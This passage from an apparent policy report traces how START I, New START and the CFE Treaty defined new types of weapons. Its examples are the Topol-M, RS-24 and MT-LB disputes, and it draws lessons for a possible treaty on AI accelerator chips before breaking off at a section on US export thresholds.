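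A second rule also set a limit of 21 percent, this time on how much a party could raise the throw-weight of an existing type. A missile that exceeded this limit was therefore illegal unless it qualified as a new type, either because its first stage had changed enough or because it met one of the other criteria.

Disputes over throw-weight were likely, as the SS-25 had shown. Under START I, if the parties disagreed about a declared value, the owner's figure applied until they settled the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing body for such questions. This favoured the owner, but the other side now had better evidence for challenging the figure, because the treaty banned encrypting or jamming telemetry, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over tapes of the signals from its flight tests.

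### Bargaining over throw-weight

The United States had based its case against the SS-25 on throw-weight, but in the START negotiations the Soviet Union wanted throw-weight in the definition. When the two foreign ministers met in Washington and Houston in December 1990, the Soviet side proposed SALT II's five percent test, which included throw-weight. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) instructed the American negotiators to refuse, because throw-weight would bring "ambiguities and compliance concerns similar to those in SALT II". The Soviet side informally suggested a five percent change in length as a compromise, which the Americans also rejected.

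By June 1991 Bush was willing to use throw-weight as a criterion for a new type of missile if the required increase was large enough. In a letter that Secretary of State James Baker delivered on 7 June, he proposed that a missile count as a new type if it had at least 30 percent more throw-weight than its predecessor and a first stage that differed in length by at least 5 percent. The Soviet embassy delivered the reply, *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, on 15 June. Gorbachev accepted the 5 percent for the first stage, as a concession to American worries about verification, but proposed 15 percent for throw-weight.

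Gorbachev argued that a party could design a new missile for its existing launchers that matched the old one in size, fuel and stages and differed only in throw-weight, the weight it could carry. If the margin was 30 percent, the party could increase throw-weight by nearly that much and still count the missile at its old warhead number. A missile counted as ten warheads might then have room for thirteen, and the 40 percent rule would not apply because it covered only new types.

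The next day, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991) called the Soviet arguments against a higher figure "spurious". James Timbie, who had written the 1985 memorandum on the American case against the SS-25, drafted the telegram. He noted that the Soviet figure had already risen from 5 percent to 10 and then 15, and he wanted at least 20 to 25. He expected to get that because Gorbachev had written that the answer must lie between 10 and 30.

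On 14 July Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, announced that they had settled every issue in the treaty except throw-weight. Three days later in London, Bessmertnykh asked to see Baker and accepted the latest version in a 15-minute meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush and Gorbachev OK Arms Pact, Plan Summit July 30-31* (1991) reported that the Soviet side had made a political decision to accept the American position, though neither government would disclose the figure. The figure was 21 percent, close to the bottom of Timbie's range.

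Edward Rowny, a former American arms negotiator, later gave a different account in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said that Bush and Gorbachev settled the definition over lunch and that the Soviet side "agreed to include throw-weight as a criterion", which implies that the demand was American. The letters and telegrams show that it was Soviet, and Rowny had resigned before these events. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the ministers had reached agreement before the lunch, where the presidents discussed the Soviet economy.

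### The numbers for the Topol-M

START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, and the Topol-M made its first flight later that month. The table compares the two missiles using the data declared under the treaty. The throw-weights are less certain than the other figures.

| Characteristic | SS-25 (Topol) | Topol-M | Change | New type under START I at | New type under SALT II at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
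| Stages | 3 | 3 | None | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None | Any change | Any change |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% | More than 5% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% | More than 5% |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10%, or 5% with added throw-weight | No such test |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% | More than 5% |
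| Throw-weight | About 1,000 kg | About 1,200 kg | About +20% | +21%, with first-stage change | More than 5% |

The Topol-M did not meet any of the START I criteria for a new type. Its first stage is 6.8 percent shorter, which is too small a change to make the missile a new type on its own but enough to meet half of the last criterion. The other half required a throw-weight of at least 1,210 kilograms, and the Topol-M apparently fell about 10 kilograms short. Russia still had to declare it a variant because its length, first-stage length and diameter each changed by more than the three percent threshold.

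Under SALT II, the Topol-M would have been a new type because its throw-weight was about 1,200 kilograms. The limit was 1,050 kilograms, 5 percent above the Topol's 1,000. The Topol-M would have passed the other tests, but its launch weight was only 155 kilograms below the limit of 47.355 tonnes. The launch weights in the data are calculated, and if the Topol-M's was too low by a third of one percent, the missile would have exceeded that limit too.

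Whether the Topol-M counted as a new type under START I depended partly on how the treaty measured a first stage. The declared data give the SS-25's first stage a full length of 8.10 metres and the Topol-M's 8.04, a difference of 0.7 percent. For new-type claims, however, the length of a solid-fuel stage was essentially that of its motor, so the table lists 7.4 and 6.9 metres. If the negotiators had used the full length, the Topol-M could not have met the last criterion, regardless of how much it carried.

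The parties also rounded declared throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms. If the declared values were 1,000 and 1,200 kilograms, the true ones could have been anywhere from 975 to 1,025 and from 1,175 to 1,225, and the real increase anywhere from 14.6 to 25.6 percent. That entire range is above SALT II's five percent margin, but it includes START I's 21 percent, so no one could tell from the declared figures alone whether the real increase was above or below START I's margin.

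The United States nevertheless accepted the classification. The State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* includes a reference list for inspectors, with dimensions of 7.4 by 1.80 metres for the SS-25 and 6.9 by 1.86 metres for the "RS-12M, Variant 2", the treaty's name for the Topol-M. The two governments added the Topol-M entry by a numbered agreement in the joint commission. Inspectors therefore had separate dimensions for the two missiles, even though both counted as the same type.

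### Whether the definition was made to fit

At least one specialist on Russian nuclear forces has argued that the negotiators designed the definition so that the Topol-M could pass as a variant, although it was really a new missile. The close fit makes this plausible, as does the special clause on successors to the SS-25, which shows that the negotiators had such a missile in mind. Bush also warned in his letter against criteria "designed to accommodate missiles under development", but he was worried about the opposite case, because the Americans suspected in 1991 that Moscow wanted a future missile to count as new.

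The bargaining positions support the same conclusion. The next table applies each one to the Topol-M's eventual measurements, assuming that the other margins in the American proposals were the same as in the final treaty.

| Proposal | Throw-weight criterion | Topol-M would be |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, December 1990 | More than 5% | New |
| American, December 1990 | None | Old |
| American, June 1991 | +30%, with 5% change in first stage | Old |
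| Soviet, June 1991 | +15%, with 5% change in first stage | New |
| Final treaty, July 1991 | +21%, with 5% change in first stage | Old |

Moscow could have accepted the American definition in December 1990, under which its next missile would have counted as an SS-25. Instead it spent seven months pressing for a throw-weight criterion that would have made the Topol-M a new type. This suggests it did not want the missile to count as an SS-25, perhaps because the SS-25's count of one warhead ruled out putting several on the Topol-M. If anyone tailored the definition to the Topol-M, it was more probably the American side, which had reason to limit the SS-25's successor to one warhead.

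This could explain the odd figure of 21 percent, since a 1,200-kilogram missile would have counted as a new type under a 20 percent threshold but not under a 21 percent one. But neither president's letter names the Topol-M or gives a planned throw-weight for it, and negotiators bargaining between 15 and 30 percent would also be likely to settle on a figure a little above 20.

Russia could equally have designed the missile to fit the definition. More than three years passed between the signing of the treaty and the Topol-M's first flight, which was enough time to adjust the design. Throw-weight was especially easy to control, because the official figure for an existing type was the greatest throw-weight its owner had demonstrated. Russia could keep the Topol-M's figure at 1,200 kilograms by never testing it with a heavier load, even if the missile could carry one. For a new type, Russia would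 have had to demonstrate the full calculated capacity.

By the mid-1990s Russia also had practical reasons to prefer a variant. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research centre, wrote that Russia had adopted the Topol-M quickly by drastically cutting the number of flight tests. A new type would have needed its two announced flights, and if Russia had deployed it before the eighth test, the two governments would first have had to agree on a special way to set its throw-weight. A variant avoided these requirements but kept the SS-25's count of one warhead. When Russia later wanted several warheads on a missile of this design, it had to present that missile, the RS-24, as a new type.

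## The RS-24 and the three percent rule of New START

In the SS-25 dispute, Moscow had presented a new missile as an old type. In 2007 it presented the RS-24, a Topol-M with several warheads, as a new type. Russia could not simply add warheads to the Topol-M because START I counted it as a variant of the single-warhead SS-25 (the Topol). After a Russian missile test in November 2005, *The Future of Russia’s Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Force Clarified*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, suggested that Russia might need to amend the treaty, perhaps during talks on extending it beyond 2009.

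Russia declared a new type instead. On 29 May 2007 it launched a missile with several warheads from a mobile launcher at Plesetsk and named it the RS-24. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007), thought the missile looked very much like a Topol-M in grainy television footage of the launch. By July he had confirmation that it was a Topol-M with a new warhead section for at most six warheads.

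Podvig wrote that Russian experts of all persuasions wanted multiple warheads to compensate for slow missile production, if only by making the force look bigger. He thought they were badly mistaken, but the multiple warheads greatly increased the total. His later article, *Russia’s Current Nuclear Modernization and Arms Control* (2018), cites an estimate of 180 Topol-M and RS-24 missiles with about 480 warheads. START I would have allowed these missiles only 180 warheads if all of them had counted as SS-25s.

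### Which missile to measure against

START I required a new type to differ from every type declared before it. The Topol-M was not a separate type from the Topol, but the treaty's data listed the two missiles' dimensions separately. One type therefore had two sets of measurements, and the definition of a new type did not specify which set a later missile had to differ from. Podvig showed on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the RS-24's status depended on which set was used. The table shows what a three-stage solid-fuel missile would have needed to qualify as a new type in each case, taking the throw-weights of the Topol and Topol-M as 1,000 and 1,200 kilograms. A missile had to meet the requirement in only one row.

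| START I criterion | Measured against the Topol | Measured against the Topol-M |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight | At most 40.6 t or at least 49.6 t | At most 42.5 t or at least 51.9 t |
| Length without front section | At most 16.65 m or at least 20.35 m | At most 16.1 m or at least 19.7 m |
| First-stage length | At most 6.66 m or at least 8.14 m | At most 6.21 m or at least 7.59 m |
| First-stage diameter | At most 1.71 m or at least 1.89 m | At most 1.77 m or at least 1.95 m |
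| Throw-weight, with a changed first stage | At least 1,210 kg, with a stage of at most 7.03 m or at least 7.77 m | At least 1,452 kg, with a stage of at most 6.56 m or at least 7.25 m |

The RS-24 apparently had the same dimensions as the Topol-M, including a 6.9-metre first stage. It therefore needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms to qualify as a new type relative to the Topol. That was less than one percent more than the Topol-M's throw-weight, and Podvig thought Russia could probably reach it. The RS-24 could not qualify as a new type relative to the Topol-M at any throw-weight, because its first stage was the same length.

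A difference of ten kilograms would have been very hard to check. The parties rounded declared throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms, so a true throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms would have appeared as 1,200, the same as the Topol-M's.

Russia had a fair case under the treaty's wording. The definition compared missiles with types, and the United States had agreed that the Topol-M was only a variant. In a statement to the treaty's joint commission, published by the Defense Department, American officials had listed it among the variants of the SS-25, separately from any new type of mobile missile. But the Topol-M was also "an ICBM" of the SS-25 type, so the same words could require a new missile to differ from it too. This stricter reading fit the rule's purpose better, because the negotiators had meant new-type status to require significant engineering work, and adding ten kilograms of throw-weight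 hardly qualified.

A chip treaty would have to settle in advance whether a new type must differ only from the original version of an existing type or also from its declared variants. Suppose an accelerator type has a recorded speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second, and a new type must differ by at least 10 percent. The maker declares a variant at 1,090 trillion and then builds a chip that runs at 1,110 trillion. If a new type must differ only from the original, this chip is a new type, although it is less than 2 percent faster than the variant. If it must also differ from the variant, the chip belongs to the old type. But a chip at 1,190 trillion would then belong to the old type too, and once the maker declared that chip a variant, so would one at 1,300 trillion. The type could keep getting faster without limit. START I prevented this for throw-weight with a separate 21 percent cap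 on increases within an existing type.

### A prototype until the treaty ran out

Podvig also saw that Russia might not have to prove anything. Because the RS-24 was a prototype, it did not yet need a warhead number or an official throw-weight. Readers of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007) quoted a rule that let Russia wait to provide these figures until five days after the twentieth flight test or 30 days before the first deployment, whichever came first.

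START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007) reported that after the second test, in December 2007, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Nikolai Solovtsov, expected about five more flights and about three years of work before deployment. That would make about seven flights in all, well short of twenty, and put the first deployment around the end of 2010. RIA Novosti (2008) reported that a third launch was planned for late 2008. On that schedule, START I would expire before Russia had to declare a throw-weight.

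This was partly circular, since only a new type could have prototypes. By calling the RS-24 a prototype, Russia claimed that it was a new type before having to supply the throw-weight that might have proved it. If the missile was really an SS-25, Russia had broken the treaty on the first flight by testing it with more than one warhead.

Podvig believed that, despite the exemption, Russia had to report the missile's size and launch weight at once. These figures would have shown whether the RS-24 matched the Topol-M. He expected them in the data exchange of July 2007, but the RS-24 did not appear there. His readers disagreed about whether the omission was a breach or whether the rules allowed Russia to wait.

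Prototype status also kept Russia from having to count more warheads on the missile than the three its early flights seemed to involve. START I's 40 percent rule would have set a minimum of four for a new type with a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms, assuming a round figure of 100 kilograms for each reentry vehicle. Russia began deploying the missile in 2010, after START I's restrictions had lapsed.

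A similar exemption for AI accelerators would need different limits, because twenty flight tests take years but an engineer can run a chip twenty times in a day. A company could also train models on thousands of "test" chips. A treaty could instead cap the number of prototype chips and the time they stay exempt, and require the owner to submit the chips' measurements before the first one leaves the factory.

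### What the two governments put on record

Russia and the United States recorded their practical arrangements in December 2007, in statements to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The Defense Department's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) contains both sides' commitments. Russia declared the RS-24 a prototype of an ICBM for mobile launchers. It had converted one Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24 by replacing cables and boxes of equipment, and promised to mark the launcher with paint or something similar. That so few changes were needed suggests the two missiles were similar.

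American monitors watched the gate of the Votkinsk factory, which made both missiles. Russia told them to recognise the RS-24's launch canister by a removable red section at the front and a four-digit number painted on the left side. The United States agreed that these features were enough to identify the canister. It used the phrase "RS-24 ICBM prototype" in these arrangements but did not state that the missile met the definition of a new type.

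A leaked State Department cable, *JCIC-XXXIV-GUIDANCE-001* (2009), shows that American officials privately pressed Russia on whether the RS-24 was a new type. Podvig had thought in July 2007 that Washington had decided not to challenge the missile, since the Bush administration did not intend to extend START I. But at the 2007 session American officials asked how the RS-24 differed enough from the Topol-M to qualify. The two sides discussed the question again in November 2008 without resolving it, and by May 2009 Russia had still not explained why the SS-25 should be the baseline. In the cable, the State Department told the American delegation to keep asking, and to point out that Russia's own data showed very similar acceleration for the two missiles in flight tests.

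The red section was less useful than it had sounded, because Russia had fitted it so that the missile could travel in existing railcars and replaced it with a longer section at the test range. The monitors also had trouble with the older missile, the Topol-M, because its canisters no longer matched their official photographs. The cable lists nine differences, including extra conduits, a new box and missing cables. Inspectors need up-to-date records of both missiles to distinguish them, but Russia had supplied new photographs only of the RS-24.

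Senator Jon Kyl made the accusation openly in a floor speech in October 2009, saying that Russia had cheated, "if not in the letter of the START agreement, at least in its spirit", according to The Washington Times (2010). Russia denied any violation. In 2010 the State Department reported that Russia had complied with START I's central limits throughout the treaty's 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010). The same report noted long-standing compliance issues, which another article in The Washington Times (2010) described as violations that continued until the treaty expired. Prototypes did not count toward the central limits, so Russia could comply with those limits whether the RS-24 was a new type or a variant.

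### A margin as wide as the measuring error

The two governments were by then negotiating a successor to START I. An American paper for the talks, leaked from the State Department (2009), named "new type" among the terms to define and recommended keeping START I's definitions unless there was a specific reason to change one. The negotiators did change this one. New START, signed on 8 April 2010, classed a missile as new if it differed from each type declared before in at least one of these respects:

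- the number of stages
- the propellant of any stage
- the length without the front section, by more than three percent
- the length of the first stage, by more than three percent
- the diameter of the first stage, by more than three percent

The negotiators dropped both throw-weight and launch weight, so an inspector could now check every numerical criterion with a measuring tape.

The official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that the negotiators chose three percent to match "the tolerance for measurements taken during exhibitions and inspections". An item counted as confirmed if an inspector's measurements were within three percent of its declared dimensions. For example, a first stage declared at 6.9 metres passed if it measured between 6.69 and 7.11 metres.

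New START turned START I's threshold for a compulsory variant into the threshold for a new type. Owners could still declare variants, but only for smaller differences.

The Topol-M, a variant under START I, would be a new type under this rule. Its first stage is 6.8 percent shorter than the Topol's, by the measure that START I used for new-type claims, and 3.3 percent wider. The whole missile, without its front section, is 3.2 percent shorter. The Topol-M therefore exceeds the three percent margin in all three dimensions, although one would be enough.

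Two of these differences are very close to the three percent threshold. Three percent of the Topol's 1.80-metre diameter is 5.4 centimetres, and the Topol-M is 6 centimetres wider, so it exceeds the threshold by 6 millimetres. If the declared diameters are rounded to the nearest centimetre, the true difference could be between 2.8 and 3.9 percent. The difference in overall length is similarly uncertain. Rounding does not put the first-stage difference in doubt, but that difference depends on measuring the motor, since the full lengths of the two missiles' first stages differ by only 0.7 percent. Setting the threshold to match the measuring error still leaves doubt about missiles close to it.

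Article III of the treaty lists the RS-12M (the Topol), the RS-12M2 (the Topol-M) and the RS-24 as separate existing types. Russia had declared the RS-24 an existing type, so it never had to show that the missile differed from the Topol-M by three percent. The RS-24 would have failed that test because the two missiles have the same dimensions, stages and propellant. The United States calls the Topol-M the SS-27 Mod 1 and the RS-24 the SS-27 Mod 2, which reflects their resemblance.

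### Warheads counted one by one

The United States had less reason to contest the label in 2010, because a missile's type no longer determined its warhead count. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. The two sides exchanged lists of each missile's count, and inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its reentry vehicles. The treaty allowed ten such inspections a year at operational bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

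Suppose Russia deployed 100 RS-24s with four warheads each. Under START I, whether each missile could legally carry all four warheads or only one depended on how the RS-24 was classified. Under New START, the missiles counted as 400 warheads under either classification, and the count fell to 200 if Russia removed two warheads from each missile.

Throw-weight mattered less too under New START, which dropped START I's cap of 3,600 tonnes on the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles. New START also allowed new types within its overall limits, so the parties no longer needed the extensive telemetry that START I had required. Each party shared recordings of at most five launches a year.

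A three percent margin would have been risky under START I, because an owner could have claimed a new type and a new warhead number by making a 7.4-metre first stage 25 centimetres longer. Under New START, the same change gained the owner little beyond the exemption for prototypes, which the treaty kept. The new type also brought obligations, such as exhibiting the missile to the other side and giving it a launch canister that inspectors could tell from those of other types. A chip treaty could use an equally narrow margin for die area or package size if the type label served mainly to identify the chip. If the label also determined how many chips a country could own, makers would have reason to redesign a package just to qualify as a new type.

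Inspectors could count actual warheads only because the missile's owner let them get close to it. Russia covered the front section during inspections to protect its design, and the United States had objected to the Topol-M's soft cover since 2003. The cover was much larger than a single reentry vehicle needed, and inspectors could neither measure it nor see where it was attached. New START still allowed covers, but inspectors had to be able to tell how many reentry vehicles were underneath.

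New START's negotiators did not extend this method to bombers, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on them day to day, so an actual count would have been zero.

New START also had a separate term, "new kinds", for strategic weapons outside its definitions of missiles and bombers. Either side could raise the question of such a weapon in the joint commission, but the side that owned the weapon did not have to delay deployment during the discussions. Podvig wrote in 2018 that existing agreements did not cover Russia's planned boost-glide vehicle, nuclear-powered cruise missile or nuclear-powered underwater drone. Similarly, a treaty rule that sorts accelerators into types would not apply to a processor outside that treaty's definition of an accelerator.

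### The RS-26

Russia's next missile in this family, the RS-26, raised a question about range under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2012 Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington*. The National Strategic Research Institute puts that flight at 5,700 kilometres and presumes it was meant to qualify the missile as an ICBM. Later flights covered only about 2,000 kilometres, so critics in the United States called the RS-26 an intermediate-range missile in disguise. The Federation disagreed, noting that the US Navy had also flown a long-range Trident missile over a short distance.

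In 2012 a Russian general staff source said the RS-26 had "nothing new in the missile itself" except its warhead section. But TASS's *Prototype of new RS-26 ICBM to be shown to US side* (2015) reported that in April 2015 the Russian space agency had awarded a contract to show the "new-type RS-26 ICBM" to American inspectors at Votkinsk by the end of the year. These descriptions need not conflict, because a modest redesign can change a missile's length by more than three percent. TASS described the RS-26 as lighter than the RS-24, but New START did not count weight when defining a new type, so the claim that the RS-26 was one must have rested on its dimensions, stages or propellant. Russia later left the missile out of its armament programme for 2018 to 2027.

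### Since February 2026

The exchange of information broke down before New START expired. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, though it promised to keep to the central limits. The State Department (2025), which considered the suspension legally invalid, reports that Russia then stopped providing notifications, data updates and telemetry, and did not allow inspections. From then on, US inspectors could not measure a Russian missile to check its type.

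In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In June the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) wrote that the United States still appeared to be keeping within the old limits. No treaty now limits the two countries' strategic weapons or requires either country to declare a new type of missile or exhibit one to the other.

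## The lists of existing types in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, covered tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and aircraft that factories had been producing for decades. The missile treaties covered a few thousand large weapons, which each side could watch the other test. The CFE's negotiators defined each category of weapon in words and listed by name the types that already belonged to it, but set no percentage margin for a new type.

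Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every item counted as one, so a Soviet T-34 from the Second World War used up as much of the tank limit as a new American M-1.

### Definitions and names

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. The unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, tools, crew and removable reactive armour, so it does not depend on how the vehicle is loaded. The treaty still covered a vehicle just below 16.5 tonnes if it had a 75-millimetre gun and weighed at least 6 tonnes. Such a vehicle counted as a heavy armament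 combat vehicle, and each alliance could have only 1,500 of them.

The negotiators applied the definition to the tanks in service in 1990 and listed 21 names covering both alliances' tanks. They kept the list short by naming only basic types. According to an official American analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the entry "M-60" stood for the M-60A1, the M-60A1 Rise/Passive and the M-60A3. Under the "type rule" described in the analysis, every model and version of a listed tank counted as that tank. Models and versions were roughly equivalent to variants in START I, but nobody had to measure how far they differed from the original.

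The negotiators settled some questions about the lists by bargaining. They left a Soviet 100-millimetre anti-tank gun off the artillery list because, although it could fire indirectly as artillery does, it was inaccurate in that role. They also agreed that the Centauro, an Italian armoured vehicle still in development, would count as a tank once it entered service, although it had wheels instead of tracks. According to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate with a commentary, they added a sentence on future wheeled vehicles to the definition of a tank so that it would cover the Centauro.

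Each name on the lists came with data and photographs. For a tank, the country that owned it supplied the type, the national name, the gun's calibre and the unladen weight. For an aircraft, it supplied only the names. It also chose one model of each type as the "exemplar" and photographed it from the side, the front and above, next to a gauge marked in half-metres. Other models needed their own photographs only if they looked significantly different from the outside. The countries exchanged the data and photographs in Vienna the day before they signed the treaty. Each country was responsible for the accuracy of its own data, and agreeing to the lists did not mean accepting another country's figures.

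### How a new model entered the list

Suppose Poland had developed a new tank in the 1990s. While the army used it only for research and development, the tank would not have counted under the treaty. The treaty set no cap on such test items, but a country that reported an unusually high number of exempt items for more than two years in a row had to explain why if another country asked.

Once the tank entered service in the treaty area, Poland had to notify every other party and send the data and photographs. It had to do the same for a new model or version of a type already on the list. The parties then had 60 days to begin updating the list in the Joint Consultative Group, where every party had a seat. The White House commentary describes the 60 days as the deadline for finishing the update, but the treaty text required only that it start by then.

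A notice like Poland's was the normal way to add an entry to the list, but any party could put any question about the treaty on the group's agenda. The group decided by consensus, so a single objection could block a change. If nobody objected, the new entry took effect without ratification, because the treaty did not treat updates to the lists as amendments. This meant that 22 parliaments did not have to vote on each new vehicle.

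The limits applied to every tank that met the definition, whether or not it was on the list, so a country could not keep a tank out of the count by blocking its listing. The type rule already covered unlisted models of listed types.

The treaty was weaker when a country failed to report something. According to the White House commentary, another party could raise the matter privately or in the group, and the country that owned the item had to explain why it had not reported it. No court or panel of experts could decide the question, and parties that were not satisfied with the explanation could take whatever action the treaty or international law allowed.

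### The look-alike exception

Armies put radios, mortars, repair gear and other equipment on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier. The treaty called such a vehicle a look-alike if it resembled the carrier on the outside, had no gun of 20 millimetres or more, and could not carry an infantry squad because of how the owner had built or modified it. Look-alikes did not count towards the limits, but their owners had to report them and accept inspections.

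For these vehicles, the negotiators reversed the level of detail, listing carriers by type but look-alikes by individual model. For example, the Soviet BTR-40 was a listed carrier, and only its command-post model, the BTR-40 CP, was on the look-alike list. Every other BTR-40 counted as a carrier, even if it could not carry troops. A state that wanted to exempt another model needed every other party to agree, so the model still counted if the Joint Consultative Group reached a stalemate.

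A chip treaty could use the same default. If it listed an accelerator by the name of its die, every product made from that die would count until the parties agreed to exempt it, even if the maker announced it as a slower model.

### The MT-LB

The hardest case was the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle. East European armies used it to carry infantry, as did Soviet units in the far north, where it coped well with snow and ice. But the Soviet Union used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns, and it insisted that the vehicle should not appear in the treaty at all. NATO countries had reason to resist, because the vehicle that towed guns was the same one that carried troops.

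The two sides eventually settled on a Soviet proposal. The MT-LB went on the list of carriers, with a footnote that let the owner turn it into a look-alike by removing the infantry seats on the left-hand side and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor in at least six places. The owner had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to make these changes and did not have to make them at the special sites where inspectors watched other vehicles being destroyed. Any MT-LB without the changes counted as a carrier.

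The Soviet Union reported 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed the treaty and declared that all but 1,300 were modified look-alikes. The footnote thus excluded 8,900 vehicles from the count, equal to 30 percent of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to the whole Warsaw Pact and 45 percent of the 20,000 allowed to any one country. Counting them would have forced the Soviet Union to destroy or convert thousands more vehicles to get under its ceiling, which would have cost much more than the few welds needed to turn an MT-LB into a look-alike.

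Modified and unmodified MT-LBs looked the same from the outside, so the treaty required the photographs of each look-alike to include an interior view showing the feature that distinguished it from a carrier. In an MT-LB, an inspector would check that the seats were missing and the racks were welded. The owner could keep inspectors away from shrouded or sensitive equipment, but it then had to declare how many treaty-limited items were there and take steps to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more.

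According to the American analysis, the welding was as effective at removing the MT-LB's ability to carry troops as the changes NATO countries had made to many of their own look-alikes. The US government had an interest in this conclusion because it was then asking the Senate to approve the treaty. The comparison was still fair in one respect, because NATO also had a long list of look-alikes, including about 20 models of the American M113 carrier.

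Negotiators allowed several other exceptions, and most had a numerical cap that the MT-LB's lacked.

| Item | Condition for leaving the count | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| MT-LB | Left-hand seats removed and ammunition racks welded | None |
| Two-seat trainer versions of seven older Soviet-built combat aircraft | All weapon equipment removed, or proof that there was none | 550 per country, including at most 130 MiG-25Us |
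| Mi-24 R and K helicopters | Equipment for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling | 100, all Soviet |

The rules for the trainers were also stricter. The owner had to send the other parties photographs of each component before and after its removal, at least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model. Inspectors could examine the disarmed aircraft, and any party had 30 days to object. The parties could add to the list of look-alikes but never to the list of eligible trainers.

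### Disputes after the settlement

The compromise settled how the treaty would treat the MT-LB, but arguments about look-alikes continued. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) lists several as still unresolved. Armenia had apparently not declared all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a larger relative of the MT-LB. The department accused Russia of failing to declare some look-alikes, and of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later not reporting them at all.

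It also accused Russia of wrongly describing some armoured vehicles as ambulances. The treaty counted ambulances built on carriers neither as carriers nor as look-alikes, because the Geneva Convention gives them special status. Falsely describing a carrier as an ambulance therefore hid it even better than describing it as a look-alike, because look-alikes still had to be reported. The department judged that none of its compliance concerns was militarily significant for the United States or for NATO as a whole.

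Russia stopped applying the treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7* reported. The treaty still exists formally but has no practical effect.

As Russia lost vehicles in Ukraine, it took thousands of MT-LBs out of storage and sent them into battle as improvised troop carriers, according to Trench Art, a military news site. Some may have been among those that Moscow had once declared unable to carry a squad. An army workshop could probably cut six welds and put the seats back easily, so the modification was more like a firmware limit on a chip than like a burned fuse, which is permanent.

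### A list or a percentage

SALT II had no list of older missiles with their measurements. Such a list would have prevented part of the SS-25 dispute. But a list of names alone would not have shown whether the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13 or a new missile. The CFE Treaty never defined how much a tank had to change before it became a new type.

The lists followed no consistent rule. The American M2 and M3 Bradley shared one entry, as did the Soviet Mi-8 and Mi-17 helicopters, while the closely related SU-17, SU-20 and SU-22 aircraft had three separate entries. This did little harm because every tank or aircraft counted as one, whether it was a new type or a new version of an old one. Unlike in START I, where warhead counts made the boundary between types important, the important boundary in the CFE Treaty was between counted and uncounted vehicles, which is where the look-alike disputes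 arose.

A chip treaty that limited computing power would need more than a list of type names. Suppose it counted every accelerator of a listed type as 10 points and applied the CFE type rule to all models and versions. A maker could sell a chip 30 percent faster than the original as a new version, and it would still count as 10 points. A 10 percent test would make the chip a new type with its own count, provided the two sides agreed on how to measure its speed.

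But a percentage test on size or weight would not have worked for the MT-LB, because removing a bench and welding in some racks left its length and width unchanged and barely changed its weight. The negotiators needed a rule about what the vehicle could do, and they had to name the exact changes that would satisfy it.

The CFE Treaty classified new weapons by the fixed figures in its definitions. An inspector could determine whether a new vehicle was a tank by measuring its weight and gun, without comparing it to an older tank. This avoided the problem of an uncertain baseline, but a designer could still design a weapon to fall just below a figure. The White House commentary gave the example of a future vehicle with a gun smaller than 75 millimetres but more capable than existing ones.

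The negotiators had tried to prepare for this by putting a general description of a tank, based on its firepower, mobility and protection, above the figures. If a new vehicle met the description but not the figures, the Joint Consultative Group could change the figures to include it. But the group needed consensus, so the country that had built the vehicle could block the change.

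## US export thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

The CFE Treaty defined tanks using fixed figures that designers could stay below. Since October 2022, the United States has published similar thresholds for AI chips in its rules on which chips companies need a licence to sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues these rules, can change the thresholds without another country's consent. It has done so partly because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, designed new chips to stay below the earlier ones.

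### Two conditions joined by "and"

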